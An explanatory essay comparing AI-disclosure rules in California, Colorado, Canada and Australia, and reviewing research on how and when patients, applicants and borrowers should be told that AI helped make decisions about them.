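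Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments but not landlords. It covers technology that assists or replaces human judgement, so it would apply whether a benefits officer followed a score nine times in ten or five times in ten.

Australia's new rule starts on 10 December 2026. It covers a computer program that makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it, if the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. A program that produces a score a manager follows 90 times out of 100 almost certainly qualifies. But the organisation only has to describe these decisions, and the kinds of personal information involved, in its privacy policy.

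| | Trigger | Does it cover the score? | How people find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Only if the human's review is inadequate | A notice before or when the business collects their data |
| Colorado | Output materially influences the decision | Yes | A posted or individual notice beforehand, and an individual one within 30 days of a bad outcome |
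| Canada | Technology assists or replaces human judgement | Yes, if a federal official uses it | A notice from the department |
| Australia | A program makes the decision or does something substantially and directly related to it | Almost certainly | The privacy policy |

A rule that requires notice in many situations doesn't guarantee that the notice will be useful. Australia's rule would cover the rental manager, but her applicants would learn very little from the notice. California's rules may not cover her, but if they do, her applicants can also opt out of the technology or, if the landlord chooses to offer this instead, appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

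California's rules often won't apply to borrowers and patients, because the underlying privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial and health privacy laws cover. Colorado's law is more useful to someone refused a loan. A lender can comply by adding a brief statement about the system, and instructions for learning more, to the refusal letter that federal law already requires. Borrowers in Colorado should therefore learn about the technology, which federal law doesn't require lenders to disclose.

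Colorado exempts tools that people use solely to summarise or draft information for administrative review. This exemption makes sense for a tool that tidies up a letter. But if a program summarises an applicant's references and leaves out the best one, the omission can change the decision even though the program never produces a score.

### Ask, tell or neither

These laws mostly ask how far AI influenced a decision. Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu of Stanford University start instead from what could happen to the patient. Their framework in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* is for tools with human oversight. Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides, presents it as two questions:

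- How great is the risk of physical harm? This depends on the tool, how likely its errors are to reach patients, and how serious the harm could be.
- Does the patient have a meaningful opportunity to exercise agency, either by opting out or by acting differently in a way that protects their interests?

The answers help a hospital decide whether to ask for permission, tell the patient or do neither. They differ across four common uses of AI.

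Software that records a visit and drafts the note seldom causes physical harm directly, though a wrong dose in the record could. The patient can refuse the recording, and the doctor can type the note instead. Asking for the patient's consent makes sense here, and Mello's slides include a sample consent form.

Triage software can do serious harm if it leaves a scan showing a stroke near the bottom of the radiologist's list. But a patient in an emergency department cannot choose another queue, and stopping to explain the software could cause a delay. The framework therefore gives little reason to notify this patient individually. The hospital can protect the patient better by testing how often the software ranks urgent cases too low. An outpatient who waits a week for a result has more use for a notice, because he can call if his symptoms get worse.

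The answer would also change if no human read the scans. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software may classify an X-ray without a radiologist reviewing the result. They report that patients are not told about the AI and have no formal way to ask for a human check.

An error in an AI's proposed diagnosis can cause serious harm, and it may well reach the patient because doctors often follow wrong suggestions. A patient who knows that AI was involved can ask questions or get a second opinion before agreeing to treatment. The hospital should therefore tell the patient about the AI, and it should ask permission if it can offer a diagnosis without it.

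The risk from an AI-drafted message depends on its subject. Telling patients that AI drafted a message also makes sense, because they can then check an odd instruction with the clinic before following it. UC San Diego Health puts this disclosure in the message itself. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* quotes the label: "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name. If the physician sends a draft unchanged, "edited" is false, so the hospital would need a second version of the label.

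The framework is less useful for people who cannot act on a notice but would still like to know. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues, 2026) proposes notifying these patients anyway, with written disclosure for low-risk systems, simple agreement for intermediate ones such as note-taking software, and full informed consent for high-risk ones. It would require full consent for a system that clinicians are very likely to follow automatically, because human oversight may then exist only in name.

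Stein and colleagues based their proposal on interviews with 20 members of patient advisory councils at an American hospital network. The participants were mostly female, white and highly educated, so their views may not be typical. In a survey before the interviews, they strongly agreed that all patients should be informed about AI (4.48 on a five-point scale) but were close to neutral about a right to opt out (3.33). This is some evidence that people value knowing about AI even when they don't want a right to opt out.

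Stein and colleagues also argue that a doctor who overrules the AI need not mention it, because patients expect doctors to weigh conflicting information. That is reasonable when the AI has raised a clear false alarm, but less convincing when two treatments are medically acceptable and the patient has to choose between them.

### Why professionals should not decide alone

*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026) gives hospitals a reason not to let each doctor judge when a notice is necessary. In August 2025, the researchers showed 727 Americans a short description of someone writing with AI. Participants imagined being either the writer or the reader, then said whether the writer needed to disclose the use of AI.

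Writers had 79.7 percent lower odds than readers of considering disclosure necessary. If 80 percent of readers considered it necessary, for example, those odds would mean that about 45 percent of writers did, not the 16 percent you would get by cutting the percentage itself by 79.7 percent.

The gap also depended on how much the writer directed the AI. The 79.7 percent applies when the writer gave it little direction. According to the same statistical model, the gap almost disappears when the writer steered the AI towards a definite plan. Readers thought disclosure more necessary when the AI took the lead, whereas writers thought it slightly less necessary. People may therefore be least willing to disclose AI use when their readers most want to know.

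When writers copied the AI's text with few changes, readers' odds of wanting disclosure rose by a factor of about 2.6. Neither the writer's effort nor the text's purpose had a significant effect. The examples were texts such as cover letters, tutorials and stories, so a doctor writing to a patient might feel a stronger duty to disclose. But a nurse who approves dozens of AI drafts a day is much like the writers who let the AI lead.

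Mello recommends that hospitals set a notification policy for each tool, which takes the decision away from the person with the most reason to think a notice is unnecessary. AI suppliers can also set conditions. In fields such as health care, law and insurance, Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy requires a qualified professional to review the output, and customers who present it directly to consumers must disclose the AI. A doctor who reads the output and explains it in her own words may not be presenting it directly.

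In 2024, OpenAI's policy prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without both review by a qualified professional and disclosure of the AI's help and its limitations. The October 2025 version still required a licensed professional's involvement in advice that needs a licence, but no longer mentioned disclosure. California's labelling law similarly exempts medical messages that have been reviewed.

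These policies are agreements between a developer and its customers. A patient normally cannot enforce them and has probably never seen them, and the developer can change them at any time. They can still affect whether a law applies. Colorado's law exempts some general chatbots if their usage policy prohibits using the output in important decisions and nobody markets or intends them for that purpose. A rental manager who pastes applications into such a chatbot and asks whom to accept intends that use, so her employer should not count on the exemption.

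### What the notice should contain

If the rental manager refuses an applicant, her company could write any of the following:

- **The use of AI:** "We used AI in processing your application."
- **The AI's role:** "Screening software scored your application 41 out of 100, mainly because it found no record of previous rent payments."
- **The human's role:** "Our manager, Ana Ruiz, saw the score before she read your references, and refused the application."
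- **What the applicant can do:** "If you have paid rent before, send us proof by 14 March. A manager who has not seen the score will review your application."

The statement that the company used AI gives the applicant nothing to check, but the description of the AI's role lets her look for a mistake in her rental history. The sentence about Ruiz identifies who made the decision and shows that the score could have influenced how Ruiz read the references. The last sentence gives the applicant a way to seek a remedy. The four statements total fewer than 70 words.

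California's rules require some of this. A business cannot describe the purpose of its system only as making "a significant decision", and it must explain what kind of output the system produces and how the business uses it. It must also describe the human's role if that role falls short of real involvement. The rules do not require a company to describe its managers' work if they review applications properly, although applicants would probably like to know about it.

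Mello's list of what to tell patients also includes why the organisation believes the tool improves care and how it monitors the tool's performance, including for different patient groups. This is too much for one spoken sentence. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* suggests giving the information in layers, with a one-sentence disclosure, a 30-second summary of the tool's purpose and limitations, and a link to further detail. The clinician then asks the patient to explain in their own words what the AI adds and what its limits are. The whole conversation should take 60 to 90 seconds.

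Giving people more detail can change whether they agree to the use of AI. HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self-censor* (2026) describes a study of AI note-taking with 18 clinicians and 103 patients at an American academic health centre. According to TechTarget's *How to request patient consent for using ambient listening*, 81.6 percent of patients agreed to the software after a basic overview, but only 55.3 percent did after hearing more about its features, data storage and the companies involved. If a quarter of patients would change their minds after learning who stores the recording, a clinic has good reason to tell them before they agree, even though it might prefer the shorter version if it wants high take-up.

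### When to give it, and who should

A general notice, such as a sign or a paragraph in a privacy policy, is cheap and can reach people early. Colorado accepts a prominent notice before a decision if it is near the point where people deal with the organisation. A general notice is enough for routine uses that affect everyone in the same way. One person Stein and colleagues interviewed thought "one disclosure is fine per setting".

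An individual notice before the decision gives people time to act on it but cannot include the AI's conclusion. A notice sent afterwards can, and people are more likely to read it because it concerns something that has happened to them. Colorado requires a notice within 30 days after a bad outcome, with a plain description of the system's role. Worse terms can count as a bad outcome only if they are likely to limit or fundamentally change someone's access, so a borrower who accepts a slightly more expensive loan may get no notice.

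Some information is best given only to people who ask for it. In Colorado, a refused applicant can request the system's name, version and developer, and the sources of the personal data. California lets people request the logic behind their own result. The first notice can be shorter because of these rights, but they don't help someone who never received it.

A public register lists an organisation's systems in one place. Canada's federal departments must publish an impact assessment for each automated decision system that the directive covers. Few benefit claimants will look for one, but a journalist or a lawyer with several similar clients might. A register could also help a claimant's adviser find out that a system exists when the individual notice hasn't arrived.

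For most important decisions, a general notice at the start and a specific one after a bad outcome would work better together than either would alone. In medical care, the specific notice should come with the diagnosis, because a patient often has to choose a treatment before anyone knows whether the outcome is bad.

Patients in Stein and colleagues' study wanted to hear about AI from their own clinician, well before any urgent moment. Physicians Practice (2026) suggests wording for doctors who use note-taking software, including an offer to explain how it works or turn it off at any time. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* adds that a single authorisation is not enough, so clinics should ask again for specific uses. A patient who is happy to be recorded discussing a sore knee may not want to be recorded discussing depression.

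It can be hard to refuse a doctor face to face. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports experiments in which advisers revealed that they would gain if people took their advice. The disclosure made people trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was lower when someone else made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A clinic could therefore send its notice about AI before the appointment, let patients opt out online, and have the doctor answer questions in person.

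### How notices fail

People can receive too many notices to read. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. If a hospital announced every program that sorted, measured or drafted something, patients would soon stop reading the announcements. The notice about a cancer diagnosis would look much like the one about appointment reminders. California allows a business to cover several systems in one notice, which means fewer notices but can make that notice long. Leaving out trivial uses is a better solution.

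Other notices offer no option. Colorado gives people a human review after a bad outcome only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so some may learn about a system but have no way to get its decision reconsidered. Such a notice can do harm. HTN reports that patients were more likely to censor themselves about mental health, sexual health and illegal activity when AI was recording. A patient who cannot turn the software off may protect her privacy by not mentioning drug use, and her doctor may then prescribe something dangerous.

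A notice can also shift responsibility to the reader. An organisation might argue that the applicant knew about the AI and should have spotted the mistake, even though she could not see the data or test the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* describes consent as "a process rather than a liability waiver".

Disclosure may also make professionals less careful. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those whose pay rose with higher estimates suggested about $20 if their conflict of interest was secret and $24 if they had to disclose it. The estimators allowed for some of the bias but not enough, so disclosure left them worse off.

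Results from later experiments are more mixed. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain and colleagues again found that advice was more biased after disclosure. Some advisers exaggerated because they expected people to discount what they said, while others seemed to feel that a warning had made exaggeration acceptable. Ismayilov and Potters stated their result in the title of a 2013 paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. In a field experiment at the Cleveland Clinic, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) sent patients information before an appointment about industry payments to their doctors. Patients learned more about the payments, but their trust did not measurably change and they kept their appointments as often as before.

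None of these experiments involved AI, and a radiologist who uses software usually has no reason to exaggerate. The more relevant risk is that she checks the software's answer less carefully because the patient has been warned about it. Researchers could test this by giving radiologists the same scans and AI output, telling half of them that their patients had received a notice, and comparing how many of the AI's errors each group missed.

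Cain and colleagues also found in 2011 that people discounted biased advice more successfully when they saw it next to unbiased advice. For a patient, the nearest equivalent is a second opinion from a doctor who has not seen the AI's answer.

Disclosure can also improve professionals' conduct before anyone reads the notice. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and more of them avoided one when they would have to disclose it. If a hospital had to tell patients whether the radiologist had looked at their images before seeing the AI's answer, it might have radiologists look first.
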